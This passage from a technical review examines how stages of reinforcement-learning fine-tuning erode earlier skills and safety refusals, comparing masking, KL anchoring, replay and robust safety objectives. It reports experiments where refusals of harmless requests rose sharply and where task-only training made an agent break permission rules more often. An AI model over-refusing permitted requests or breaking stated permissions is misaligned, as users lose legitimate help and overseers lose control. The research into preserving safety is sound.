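| After search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After shopping | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| After instruction following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Repair by distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Repair by fine-tuning on experts' answers | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
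| Repair by averaging checkpoints | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |

The shopping stage erased nearly all the earlier gains in maths and search. RL may not be the main cause, because that stage began with SFT to teach the model to call the tools. Across the study, SFT changed the weights about three to seven times as much as RL did. But the search stage also began with SFT and lowered the maths score by only 2.5 points, so the type of task matters too.

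The last stage, which used only RL, partly restored maths and search skills, although it trained on neither. The lost skills were therefore probably still present in some form. Similarly, fine-tuned models in an earlier experiment could still recognise harmful requests after they had stopped refusing them.

An RL stage can also either improve or damage the same skill, depending on the model it starts from. When the researchers trained the original model on instruction following alone, its maths score fell from 6.5 to zero. When they applied the same kind of training after the shopping stage, the maths score rose from 6.0 to 10.2. A safety test of one RL stage may therefore not predict what that stage would do elsewhere in a pipeline.

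The repairs offer some evidence about whether penalties cause forgetting. Fine-tuning penalised nothing and used only successful answers from separately trained experts, including one in instruction following, yet it lowered the instruction-following score from 84.8 to 53.6. Distillation, which lowers the probability of tokens the teacher considers unlikely, left that score almost unchanged. The two methods also differed in how far they moved the weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of penalties. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that forgetting comes mainly from making answers less likely.

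Distillation needs a teacher for each skill worth keeping. In another test, the researchers repaired the model after the shopping stage, using the search checkpoint as the only teacher. The search score rose from 14.6 to 48.4, but the shopping score fell from 34.0 to 15.8. The researchers describe the shopping skill as largely preserved, which does not fit that drop. Four of this run's other average scores are identical to the fine-tuning repair's, so the published table may contain an error.

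### Why RL stages might coexist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about RL in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on maths, science, logic and code in separate stages, once with SFT and once with RL (GRPO). All four scores were higher than at the start after the RL stages and lower after the SFT stages, with logic dropping from 31% to 9% under SFT. The published averages, a 24.9% gain for RL and a 23.1% fall for SFT, are relative changes, and the fall comes mostly from logic.

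To explain the difference, Zhu and colleagues trained the model on each task separately and compared the weight changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.00001 between RL tasks and roughly 0.1 or more between SFT tasks. Two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.00003, so the RL changes were no more aligned than random directions would be.

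Training a model on one task can affect its performance on another even when the two tasks change the weights in unrelated ways. RL on maths raised the science score from 34.9% to 42.5%, although the two tasks' weight changes were nearly perpendicular. Another update could similarly weaken refusals. Zhu and colleagues see the distinct directions of different tasks as a reason the tasks can coexist, whereas *ACLArena* treats them as a cause of forgetting.

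In a more direct test, Zhu and colleagues trained separate specialist copies of the model with RL and added up their weight changes. The combined model kept about 94% of the specialists' performance, compared with about 65% when the same procedure was used with SFT. Subtracting the maths changes from the RL sum lowered the maths score by 3.6 points and slightly raised the other scores on average.

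However, SFT had moved the weights about 250 times as far as RL. In other experiments, Joshi and colleagues found that gentler settings removed most of SFT's forgetting, so some of the difference here may come from how far the weights moved.

The theory in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* gives penalties a protective role, because they cancel any part of the gradient that all the answers in a group share. The interference between two tasks then has the limit

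$$|\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{RL}}(i,j)| \le V_i V_j ,$$

where *V*ᵢ² bounds how much the gradients vary among answers to the same prompt in task *i*. For SFT, the limit depends instead on the full size of the gradients. In the researchers' measurements, a typical SFT gradient had a size of about 7, an RL gradient about 0.1, and the part left after the cancellation about 0.01.

Removing penalties should not greatly increase the interference on average, because with fresh samples the shared part averages out even without them. This is an inference from the earlier algebra. Zhu and colleagues did not test it, since they compared GRPO with SFT and not with RL on rewarded answers alone.

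The two studies also disagree less than they appear to, because their models and tasks differed. The model that kept its skills had already learnt to reason before the experiment and only wrote answers to set problems. The model that lost skills started as a base model and had to learn two new kinds of tool use, with an SFT phase for each. Neither study tested refusals.

### Safety first, last or throughout

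None of these company reports gives refusal or honesty scores when describing the separate stages, and none separates penalised samples from rewarded ones. The closest figures come from outside tests of open checkpoints. Latif and colleagues found small changes in opposite directions on two sets of harmful requests after Olmo 3's RL stage, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that Tülu 3 abstained less after its RL stage. The case for putting safety training at any particular point in the sequence therefore rests mainly on what that order leaves exposed to later updates.

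When safety training comes first, as in Olmo 3, every later update can affect refusals, and a maths reward will not measure any decline in them. Small losses could add up over several stages. They could also partly reverse, as losses in maths and search scores did in the last stage of *ACLArena*.

The training pipeline described in *ACLArena* ends with a safety stage, but the published scores do not show what that stage would improve or worsen. The paper cites Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as a real example. Its developers ended with a light RL stage on safety, excessive refusals and style, and included some science and coding data to preserve reasoning. With this order, no later stage can erode the refusals unless someone trains the model again. The safety training could instead erode skills learned earlier, but developers can measure that damage more easily because they already test maths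 and code closely.

When one RL stage combines maths and safety training, as in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, maths updates can still weaken refusals, but safety prompts can correct the damage as it happens. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request in all eight of its answers, so every advantage is zero. If maths training then weakens the refusal and one answer complies, that answer gets an advantage of −0.875 and each refusal gets +0.125. By the earlier algebra, penalising compliance provides seven eighths of the expected correction at that refusal rate. Dropping all penalised samples to protect safety would therefore remove most of this correction.

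## Masking and down-weighting penalised tokens

Researchers have looked for more selective remedies than dropping every penalised sample. These weaken or remove the penalty only on certain tokens or trajectories.

Masking and down-weighting address a problem with GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, points out that a failure in an otherwise reliable derivation may come from only a few decisions, and suggests that this matters more as a model improves. The penalty still applies to the whole answer, including parts that may be sound, such as polite wording, a careful statement of assumptions or the format the user wanted.

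### A failed answer of ten tokens

Suppose a model writes four ten-token answers to a question. Two are correct and have an advantage of +0.5 each, and two are wrong and have −0.5 each. Both wrong answers and one of the correct ones open with the same eight tokens, which state an assumption. The other correct answer opens differently. Each wrong answer ends with two mistaken tokens of its own. The table shows each token's total advantage across the four answers.

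| Penalty on the eight shared tokens | Each shared token | Each mistaken token |
|---|---|---|
| Full | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A quarter | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| None (masked) | +0.5 | −0.5 |

When every token in a wrong answer gets the same penalty, 80% of the total falls on the shared opening and makes it less likely. The mask makes the opening more likely and still penalises the mistakes in full.

However, the mask also discards information. The opening led to a correct answer in one attempt out of three, while the only answer without it was correct. If that pattern held over many samples, the opening would be a disadvantage on this task, and the ordinary update would correctly discourage it. With the mask, a single success makes the opening more likely, however often it fails. The masked update is therefore biased, because even on average it no longer points in the direction that raises the expected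 reward. A developer might accept that bias to protect a cautious phrase, but the mask would also protect any bad habits the model had learned.

### Leaving out fixed tokens

The simplest masks cover tokens that the developer chooses in advance. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one that Meta used in DPO to exclude special formatting tokens, including message headers and end-of-message tokens, from the loss in both the preferred and the rejected answer. When these tokens counted towards the loss, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta's researchers suspected that this happened because both answers contain the same formatting tokens, so DPO was pushing their probability up and down at once.

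The two pushes may not cancel, because the end token follows different text in each answer, so its probability depends on a different hidden state. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) gives the same reason for masking end tokens in a later family of models. The Llama 3 evidence is an observation about the model's outputs, not a measured comparison with and without the mask.

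The reverse mask is also possible. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that Ling, a large model, had trouble following formatting instructions. Its developers added a DPO stage using pairs of answers with identical reasoning but different formatting. They masked everything except the formatting so that training would not penalise valid reasoning in the rejected answers. All seven published benchmark scores rose, by 0.4 to 6.6 points. This is the closest result here to a test of an earlier behaviour, but it measures the effect of the whole extra stage, not the mask alone.

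A developer could mask stock refusal phrases in the same way. That would stop penalties from applying to them directly, but it would also prevent training from correcting a model that refuses harmless requests.

### Sparing tokens that resemble correct answers

Other methods choose the tokens automatically. Deng and colleagues found that penalties held back correct maths answers, and proposed negative token hidden reward (NTHR) as a remedy. For each token in a failed answer, NTHR uses their earlier similarity score to add up the token's similarity to the tokens in the correct answers to the same question. If the total exceeds a threshold, the trainer multiplies the token's penalty by a factor below 1. The threshold depends on how similar the correct answers are to one another by the same score.

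In tests of a single update with that factor set to zero, NTHR consistently increased the gain in likelihood for correct answers. Removing the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only modestly, so the similarity score identifies tokens whose penalties do more harm than most.

The effect on accuracy was smaller. In five comparisons using models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, NTHR averaged 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than ordinary GRPO over five maths tests. The largest gain, for the 3B model, came from solving about six more problems on the two smallest tests, while its scores on two larger ones fell.

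Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, use projection. They take the hidden states of tokens in the correct answers to a question and find the 64 directions along which those states vary most. For each token in a failed answer, they remove the part of its hidden state that lies in those directions and measure what is left:

$$R = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert (I - P)\,x \rVert^2 .$$

Here *x* is the token's hidden state after normalisation, *d* is its number of dimensions, and *P* projects it onto the directions found in the correct answers. A large residual *R* means the token has little in common with the correct answers. Suppose the states have two dimensions and the correct answers vary only along the first. A state of (3, 1) gives a residual of 0.5, and a state of (1, 3) gives 4.5. The trainer ranks the residuals within the group and converts them into weights, so the first token might keep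 a fifth of its penalty and the second all of it.

The method also multiplies the advantages of correct answers by 0.1. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* did the same to keep penalty-heavy training stable, so the fairest comparison is with its method, which penalises all tokens in a wrong answer equally.

| Test and model | GRPO | Equal penalties, rewards at a tenth | ResRL |
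|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 53.1 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.7 |
| Programming, Qwen3-4B | 39.5 | 32.8 | 43.2 |

The gains were uneven. On MATH500, one of the six maths tests, the 4B model scored 77.8% both before training and after ResRL, while GRPO raised its score to 79.9%. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, an agent trained with ResRL succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 74.8% for GRPO, but Lin and colleagues took the GRPO figure from another paper.

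The number of directions controls how much the method protects. With 8 directions, the projection missed many of the features that correct and wrong answers share, and training still penalised those features. With 128 or more, the projection also captured features of the mistakes, so the residuals no longer separated mistakes from sound steps, and training became unstable.

Both methods protect content only if it also appears in correct answers to the same question. If a model says "I don't know" in one attempt at a maths problem and every rewarded attempt gives a definite answer, the methods may treat the admission as an error. They would then penalise it in full, while removing most of the penalty from the ordinary reasoning steps around it.

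### Weakening penalties as tokens drift

Gao and colleagues weaken penalties throughout the batch without trying to identify the good tokens. Their method, Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization, replaces GRPO's sudden cut-off with a gradual one. It multiplies each token's gradient by

$$w = \operatorname{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\tau\,(r-1)}{2}\right),$$

where *r* is the token's current probability divided by its probability when sampled. The hyperbolic secant, sech, equals 1 at zero and falls towards zero on either side. The temperature τ sets how fast the weight falls, and the researchers use 1.0 for rewarded tokens and 1.05 for penalised ones. They chose a higher value for penalties because negative gradients spread to many irrelevant tokens.

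The method weights rewards and penalties only slightly differently. If a token has become three times as likely, the weight is 0.42 for a reward and 0.39 for a penalty. If it has become half as likely, the weights are 0.940 and 0.934. When the probability has not changed, both weights are exactly 1, so the method does not reduce penalties on fresh samples and would not have prevented the displacement that Deng and colleagues found after a single update.

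Gao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths with four updates per batch. Training was most stable with a penalty temperature of 1.05, less stable with 1.0 and least stable with 0.95. These settings give such similar weights that some of the difference may be chance variation between runs, although the order fits their explanation. Training also stayed stable for longer at 1.05 than with two methods that use hard cut-offs, both of which collapsed early.

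The researchers did not want to remove penalties altogether. They describe penalised tokens as crucial for exploration, in which the model keeps trying different answers. Earlier experiments support this, since output quickly became less varied without penalties. Any method that weakens penalties risks losing some of that variety.

### Dropping stale samples

 *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the exact rule for skipping stale failed answers. The trainer leaves out an answer if its advantage is negative and

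$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)} > \delta ,$$

where π_old is the model that generated the answer, |*y*| is the answer's length in tokens, and δ is a threshold. If every token in a failed answer has fallen from a probability of 0.5 to 0.4, the average is 0.22, and a threshold of 0.1 would exclude the answer. The mask thus stops the trainer from penalising an answer that has already become much less likely. DeepSeek's reasoning is that a model benefits most from its own mistakes, but that very stale failures can mislead or destabilise training. It reports better stability in some training scenarios, without figures.

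Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, remove an answer from training if the KL divergence between the model that generated it and the current model exceeds a threshold at any token. They do this whether training would reward or penalise the answer. They argue that masking only the tokens above the threshold is not enough, because it leaves the two models just as far apart.

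The theoretical support for the mask is a limit on how far the trainer's estimate of its progress can be from the real change in expected reward. The reward cannot exceed 1, but for an answer of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token, the classical limit is 1,677. The paper's best limit is between 4 and 8, which is still too loose to be of much practical use. It also holds only if the two models stay close on every text they could produce, in which case the mask would remove nothing. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, though, the mask kept training stable where ordinary clipping did not.

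Dropping whole answers biases training against long ones, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the mask removes about 10% of answers with 1,000 tokens and 63% of answers with 10,000. Li and colleagues propose variants that correct for length. Without a correction, a model would learn less from its longest and perhaps most careful reasoning.

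Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CARM*, found that opposite changes in token probability cancel out in averages like DeepSeek's. For example, if one token has become ten times as likely and another a tenth as likely, the average change is zero. Their mask averages the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, so the two add up. They compared several masks that apply to both rewarded and penalised answers. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

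| Mask | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra mask | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| Trust region masking | 54.8 | 66.9 |
| Average change, with direction | 61.6 | 67.3 |
| CARM | 63.5 | 70.4 |

CARM left out more than half of all answers and still produced the best models. Trust region masking left out a larger share and did worse.

The most relevant test applied CARM only to penalised answers, as DeepSeek does. The 9B model scored 60.3% on three years of AIME problems, compared with 75.6% when the mask also covered rewarded answers. Without any extra mask, the model averaged 70.4% on the same problems in the main comparison, so masking only penalised answers seems to have lowered the score. On a programming test, the model scored 42.2% with the penalty-only mask, below the 50.6% with the full mask but above the 38.5% without an extra mask.

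Removing stale penalties did not bring most of the benefit, as it should have if they were the main danger. One likely reason is that a rewarded answer can be just as stale, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Another is that a mask that removes many penalties and no rewards leaves the rewards outweighing the remaining penalties. DeepSeek's mask may avoid this imbalance, because it uses a different measure and could have a looser threshold.

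### Predicting the effect of a penalty

Zhou and colleagues mask single tokens instead of whole answers. Their mask removes a token from the update if the model's distribution at that position has already moved too far and the next step would move it further. The mask applies to rewards as well as penalties.

Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 when the model generated the answer, and now have 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09. If the second token was the one sampled, a rule that considers only that token would allow a penalty, because the penalty would bring its probability back towards 0.20. But most of the lost probability would go to the first token, which has already gained too much, and the third would fall further. The predictive mask blocks the penalty because it accounts for the other two tokens.

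In training runs on maths, the predictive mask improved on an otherwise identical method that checked only the sampled token. In 61 trials, however, the two rules disagreed about only 82 of the 1,435 tokens per batch that, on average, had moved too far. The distribution then moved further away for 34.2% of the tokens that only the predictive rule kept, compared with 36.9% of those that only the simpler rule kept.

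### The missing safety tests

None of these researchers tested whether their masks or weights affect refusals or honesty. Nearly all the results come from maths, programming and tool use, so any claim that these methods work as safety measures is an inference.

The inference is most plausible when the penalised samples are good refusals, as in the earlier example of refusals that GRPO penalised over a difference in style. NTHR could spare most of their tokens, because they resemble the rewarded refusal. ResRL would help less, because it ranks tokens within the group and fully penalises the highest-ranked ones even when all the answers are alike.

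Masks that compare penalised answers with rewarded ones do little to protect refusals if the reward favours compliance. A refusal would then differ from the rewarded answers and keep its penalty. Removing the penalty would not solve the problem, because rewarding compliant answers also makes refusals less likely.

In RL on maths, masking could even worsen side effects on refusals. When every answer in a group opens with the same words, the rewards and penalties on those words normally cancel. If NTHR removes the penalties, only the rewards remain, and the opening becomes more likely. That change could carry over to harmful requests if they produce hidden states similar to those of the maths prompts. Masks for stale samples can also upset this balance when they drop only some of a group's answers, although they aren't designed to spare shared words.

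## KL anchoring and replay

Masks and weights apply only to samples from the new task. KL anchoring uses a frozen copy of the model from earlier training, and replay reuses some of the data from that training.

### What the anchor holds in place

With KL anchoring, the trainer maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

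where *D* is the set of prompts for the new stage, π_ref is the frozen reference model and β is the strength of the anchor.

The trainer estimates the KL penalty from sampled tokens. The estimator used in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) gives each sampled token an extra weight of β(π_ref/π_θ − 1) in the update. Suppose β is 0.05 and a token's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. The extra weight is −0.019, which pushes the probability back down. If the probability has fallen to 0.25, the extra weight is +0.05, which pushes it back up. KL anchoring therefore makes some sampled tokens less likely in order to keep the model as it was.

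The main gap is that if *D* contains only maths problems, the trainer never computes the KL penalty on a harmful request. For example, if "Sure" and "I" were the only two possible opening words, maths training could raise the logit of "Sure" relative to "I" by 2 on every prompt, including harmful requests.

| Prompt | Opening word | Before | After | KL divergence | Cost at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
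| Maths problem | "Sure" | 99% | 99.9% | 0.006 | 0.0003 |
| Harmful request | "I" (a refusal) | 80% | 35% | 0.47 | 0.024, but never charged |

The model was already almost certain to open its maths answers with "Sure", so the shift hardly changes its behaviour there. An update that raised maths accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point would add 0.001 to the reward, more than the anchor subtracts for the shift. The same shift would remove more than half of the refusals. In a real model, the shift would differ between maths prompts and harmful prompts, but the objective doesn't measure it on harmful prompts.

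Even on prompts that *D* includes, the anchor only slightly penalises dropping a behaviour altogether. If a model stops giving an answer that had probability *p* and rescales the probabilities of the other answers, the divergence is −ln(1 − *p*). At this β, abandoning an "I don't know" that appeared 10% of the time lowers the reward by 0.005, and abandoning one that appeared 90% of the time lowers it by 0.115. The KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues found to predict forgetting takes the two models in the opposite order and would be infinite in both cases.

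### Training with and without the anchor

*Retaining by Doing* provides the most direct test, comparing GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). The test covered all four chat models and all three training tasks, with five answers per prompt and an update immediately after each batch. The models made similar gains and forgot similar amounts with and without the penalty, except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following.

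The paper does not explain the exception. A penalty on instruction-following prompts may restrain the model more widely than one on arithmetic puzzles because those prompts cover many kinds of request, although the Qwen models trained on the same prompts and showed no such effect.

The scores average the safety sets with other tests, so we can't tell from them whether the anchor protected refusals in particular. The anchored runs did preserve conversational ability. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's open-ended answers with GPT-4's, the win rates of the two larger models changed by less than two points after RL on any of the tasks. The paper gives no comparable figures for runs without the anchor.

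These runs were also short, with only two passes through the data. In a toy simulation from the same paper, RL began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. Longer or more ambitious training could create that situation, and an anchor may matter more there.

### The price of a strong anchor

An anchor can help preserve behaviour on prompts it wasn't applied to, because limiting change on one set of prompts also limits how far the shared weights move. *Safety Instincts* (2025) offers some evidence from the reverse case, where safety was the new task and general skills were at risk. With a β of 0.0001, the trained model resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and 3.7 points on the programming test HumanEval. With a β of 0.01, it resisted only 93.6%. A β of 0.005 gave the best general scores and 98.3% resistance.

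The right anchor strength depends on how much the new task requires the model to change. Shen and colleagues tried β values of 0.001 and 0.01 while training models on maths and programming. On maths, both values reduced what the models learned, yet the models still forgot more than with replay. On programming, the original model could already solve most problems in 64 tries. The stronger anchor kept most of that ability, but the model improved much less on a single try.

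A fixed reference also does not protect skills the model acquires after training begins. It can even pull the model away from them, because the reference model did not have them.

Some developers leave the anchor out of safety training too. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes GRPO with separate rewards for safety and maths and without KL anchoring. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that loosening the anchor during safety training helped the model's safety hold up better in later fine-tuning, provided the model stayed helpful and its output stayed varied. A strong anchor kept the model too close to its less safe starting point.

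### Replaying pretraining text and past successes

Replay puts earlier material back into training. An early example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). One version, PPO-ptx, added a term to the RL objective that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text:

$$\gamma\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

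A larger γ gives the old text more influence, and setting it to zero gives ordinary PPO. According to *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), replay was meant to repair losses on public language benchmarks. People preferred the answers of both versions to those of GPT-3, the model both versions started from. But pretraining text contains few refusals by a chat assistant, so this kind of replay would mostly protect general language skills.

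Shen and colleagues replayed the model's own successes instead. During GRPO they saved every correct trajectory. At each step they sampled some of the saved trajectories and added a term, weighted at a tenth of the main objective, that raised the average log-probability of their tokens. This term only makes saved trajectories more likely, and GRPO still penalises new failures.

Replay gives higher priority to questions the model has recently got wrong more often. A question with a recent success rate of 25% has a priority of 0.75. Its priority drops to zero straight after a replay and recovers over one pass through the data, so the same few questions do not dominate.

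Each cell in the table gives the result of ordinary GRPO, then the result with replay. Unrecovered loss, the researchers' measure of forgetting, is in percentage points.

| Task and model | Solved, 1 try (%) | Solved, 64 tries (%) | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4 / 96.6 | 98.0 / 100.0 | 5.7 / 2.4 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 / 58.6 | 31.8 / 59.4 | 0.2 / 1.7 |
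| Maths, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.1 / 25.5 | 54.0 / 62.7 | 9.6 / 3.4 |
| Maths, Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7 / 19.9 | 42.7 / 57.8 | 7.7 / 1.7 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 34.4 / 41.3 | 68.8 / 75.5 | 17.5 / 4.5 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.0 / 65.2 | 70.3 / 83.7 | 7.9 / 4.1 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.7 / 67.0 | 80.0 / 83.5 | 6.3 / 3.2 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 / 59.6 | 69.8 / 77.9 | 9.1 / 6.6 |

Replay reduced forgetting in every case except letter arithmetic, where the model trained with ordinary GRPO stopped learning within 150 steps and so had little to forget. With replay, the final single-try score was higher in seven cases and slightly lower in one. Replay also prevented some learning. For Qwen3-8B on maths, it made the total rise to each question's best success rate 6.1 points smaller and the unrecovered loss 13.0 points smaller, so the model finished 6.9 points higher than without replay.

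In the same study, a change that increased some penalties also helped. The researchers replaced the group average with the average of the last 64 or 128 rewards for that question. If a model used to solve a question half the time and now fails all eight attempts, each failure gets an advantage of −0.5 instead of zero. On programming, this improved single-try accuracy and preserved more of the problems the model could solve in many tries, although the model forgot more than it did with replay. The change also adds rewards when every answer is correct, so the benefit may not come from the penalties. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that penalising more failures makes forgetting worse.

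None of these tests measured safety, and the saved trajectories came only from the training questions. The same method could protect refusals if a developer put old refusals into the store from the start, but these tests did not try that.

### Safe answers to imitate

Two studies mixed safety examples into later supervised fine-tuning, not RL. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. They compared random examples with a set containing only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over the types of harm. The harm score runs from 0 to 4, and the attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that got an unsafe response.

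| Safety examples added | Harm score, random | Harm score, selected | Attack success, random (%) | Attack success, selected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58 | about 58 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

The number of examples mattered more than how they were selected, and most of the benefit came from the first 250. With more examples, the models also refused more harmless requests. The paper's headline result is a 41% reduction in harm with 0.05% more data, but that reduction matches a run with 100 examples, which is 0.5% more data.

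If "Llama 2 7B" means the base model, as the name suggests, these runs measured how well a few examples teach refusal, not how well they preserve it. Pham and colleagues also tested two chat models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The selected examples again did better than random ones, and both models were safer with 100 examples than with 50.

What the examples teach depends on the training signal that comes with them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated two signals while fine-tuning chat models on code, German summaries and science questions, one after the other. For each task they mixed 5,000 task examples with the same 500 safety examples, 350 of them harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The loss was

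$$L = \mathrm{CE}_{\text{task}} + b\,\mathrm{CE}_{\text{replay}} + a\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{replay}} .$$

The first two terms train the model to imitate the given answers to the task and safety examples. The last term is the mean squared difference between the model's logits and the original model's on the safety examples. Setting *a* and *b* to 0 or 1 switches each signal off or on. The logit term works much like a KL anchor, except that it applies to safety prompts, which an ordinary anchor doesn't cover.

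The table gives percentages averaged over three task orders, for Mistral-7B and then Llama-3-8B. OR-Bench-hard and XSTest contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless refused, OR-Bench-hard | Harmless refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1 / 5.8 | 13.0 / 72.4 | 4.8 / 4.8 |
| Task data only | 69.6 / 38.3 | 3.9 / 11.1 | 2.8 / 3.5 |
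| With imitation | 1.0 / 1.2 | 66.4 / 77.2 | 28.0 / 24.9 |
| With logit matching | 46.7 / 4.9 | 18.1 / 74.9 | 7.9 / 4.5 |
| With both | 7.1 / 1.4 | 60.5 / 72.3 | 17.3 / 10.5 |

Training on task data alone made both models refuse fewer requests, harmful and harmless. Matching the original logits prevented most of this change, but Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, as it had before. Imitation almost eliminated harmful answers but made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harder harmless requests. Matching therefore looks like the better way to preserve safety in a model that already refuses well, such as Llama. Imitation suits a model that was never very safe, if its developer can accept the extra refusals.

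Changing the mix of examples can reduce this side effect. With both signals on, the researchers used equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests for Mistral in two task orders. Refusals on OR-Bench-hard fell by 11 and 15 points, while harmful answers rose by about 6 points in one order and 1 in the other.

None of this showed up in the task scores. Mistral's average code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 whichever signals were on. Closeness to the original model's internal representation of refusal did not indicate safety either. Imitation moved Mistral much further from that representation than matching did, but still left far fewer harmful answers.

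### Safety prompts with a live reward

In RL, a developer can replay safety prompts without supplying answers, because the current model writes its own and a grader scores them. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses one reward for avoiding harm on harmful prompts and another for being helpful on harmless ones, and reports a better balance between safety and refusal than with a single preference score for all prompts. Mixing unanswerable problems into maths training works the same way for honesty.

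Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this form under RL in *Safety Mid-Training*, comparing GRPO on general prompts alone with GRPO on a mixture that also included safety prompts and safety rewards. When training started from base models, the general-only runs produced substantially less safe models than the mixed runs. A base model has little safety training to lose, so the mixture probably produced much of this gap by teaching new safety behaviour.

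The workflow experiments by Shen give clearer evidence about the loss of safety behaviour because they include scores from before RL. When the instructions restricted the model's permissions, the starting model finished the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. Training on the task reward alone lowered this to 25.0%, while training that also penalised rule-breaking attempts raised it to 91.7%. The safety reward applied to the task itself, not to a separate set of old prompts, so the result supports scoring a behaviour during RL but doesn't show how well safety prompts protect behaviour elsewhere.

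Unlike imitation, training with live rewards relies on penalties to make the model less likely to comply with harmful requests. GRPO can apply these penalties only if the answers in a group differ. If a model refuses 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight answers contain a refusal, and the rest give no signal. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) found this problem in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models trained with plain GRPO and safety rewards of 0 or 1. As the answers in each group became more alike, the training signal faded, even where unsafe behaviour remained. Training the model to imitate a few refusals could restart learning in that situation.

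*Self-ReSET* (2026) also combines replay with a live reward. It stores the beginnings of the model's own unsafe reasoning, has the model continue from them, and rewards it for ending with a safe answer. The model therefore practises on its own recent mistakes, and developers do not have to write the corrections.

### Making the safety stage withstand later training

All of these remedies rely on whoever runs the later training to use them. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead changed the safety stage, so that its effects would survive later training of an ordinary kind. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), looks for a policy π whose reward stays high even after the worst change within a set KL distance ρ:

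$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{Q:\ \mathbb{E}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \| \pi) \le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim Q}[r(x,y)] .$$

*Q* stands for the model after later training. The full objective also includes an ordinary KL anchor. The worst *Q* shifts probability towards the answers with the lowest reward, and for a fixed strength λ the problem reduces to maximising

$$-\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big].$$

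A small λ makes bad answers count heavily. Suppose one model earns a reward of 0.8 on every answer to a harmful request, and another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Ordinary RL favours the second because its average reward is 0.9, against 0.8 for the first. With λ at 0.2, the second model scores only 0.45, while the first still scores 0.8. The second model already complies with one harmful request in ten, and a small update could make it comply more often.

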